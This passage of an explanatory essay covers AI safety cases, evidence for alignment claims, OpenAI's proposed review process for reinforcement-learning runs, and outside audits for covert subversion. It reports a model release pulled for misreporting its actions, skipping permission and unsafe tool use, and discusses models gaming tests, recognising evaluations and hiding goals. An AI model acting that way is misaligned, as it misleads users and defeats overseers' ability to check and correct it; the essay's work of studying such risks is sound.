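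OpenAI doesn't claim to have established that its models have the right goals. It writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" and therefore relies heavily during research on security and on sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a model can reach.

Test results are more useful when someone states what they are supposed to support. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* discusses two kinds for misaligned AI. An inability case is an argument that the model couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried, and a control case is an argument that safeguards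 would stop it. The pump's gate, which rejects unsafe tables no matter who proposes them, supports a control case. Neither kind requires knowing the model's goals, so a good safety case can leave that question open.

When a safety case does make a claim about goals, the evidence has to match the claim:

| Evidence | Conformity | Completeness of the specification | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on realistic inputs | Limit the failure rate on similar inputs | Can expose a gap if an answer passes but people object to it | Cover only the version tested |
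| Audits for hidden objectives | Can expose a wrong goal, but finding none is weak evidence | Little bearing | Cover only the version audited |
| Study of internals | Can separate goals that produce the same outputs | Little bearing | Can reveal a mechanism that would change behaviour later |
| Monitoring in use | Can catch violations as they happen | Can turn up cases nobody foresaw | Can cover later versions if the system can't alter the monitor |

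In August 2026, OpenAI put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, while it gathered what it called "more evidence of alignment". On 28 September, it proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any such run on a frontier model. Ideally this documentation would amount to a full safety case, but the company calls that an "aspirational north star" and accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

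Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure for reviewing a safety case. Someone outside the group that wrote the case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If a discovery, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company has to be ready to pause every affected run immediately.

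The pause rule addresses the problem that old evidence may not apply to a changed system. The dissent is useful too, because a list of passed tests doesn't show which tests are missing. The proposal also recommends tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that would block a run, which would help to check one of the assumptions behind any failure rate. But, as *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express, 2026) points out, the proposal covers only training with reinforcement learning, not how a company later deploys the model.

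News also broke that day that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026) quotes *The Wall Street Journal*'s interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said that the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken, and worse about asking permission before going ahead with tasks. She added that it sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

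Tests support this kind of conclusion best, since a single genuine violation disproves conformity. The case also shows why a good record for one version doesn't carry over to the next, even when the developers make the change rather than the system itself.

OpenAI hopes to train new models from the same base. If it keeps adjusting them until they pass the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, a pass will be weaker evidence than it would have been the first time, because the process will favour any model that passes, including one that has only learned to hide the problem. Results from tests that played no part in training or choosing the models would be better evidence.

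Outside assessors can supply some of these. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire will study the models' internals. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. It will assess four claims:

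1. Training didn't reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion don't elicit it.
3. Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, the developers could detect it.

The second and third claims concern behaviour, so a model that was waiting for a better opportunity to act on a hidden goal could satisfy both. The first concerns where such a goal might have come from, so it could change the odds that the model has one, whereas a clean test record does not. The fourth matters most if the other three are wrong. Apollo plans to publish its methods and limitations as well as its conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. All four claims take the developers' intentions as given, so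 a model that faithfully followed a specification with a serious gap could still pass.
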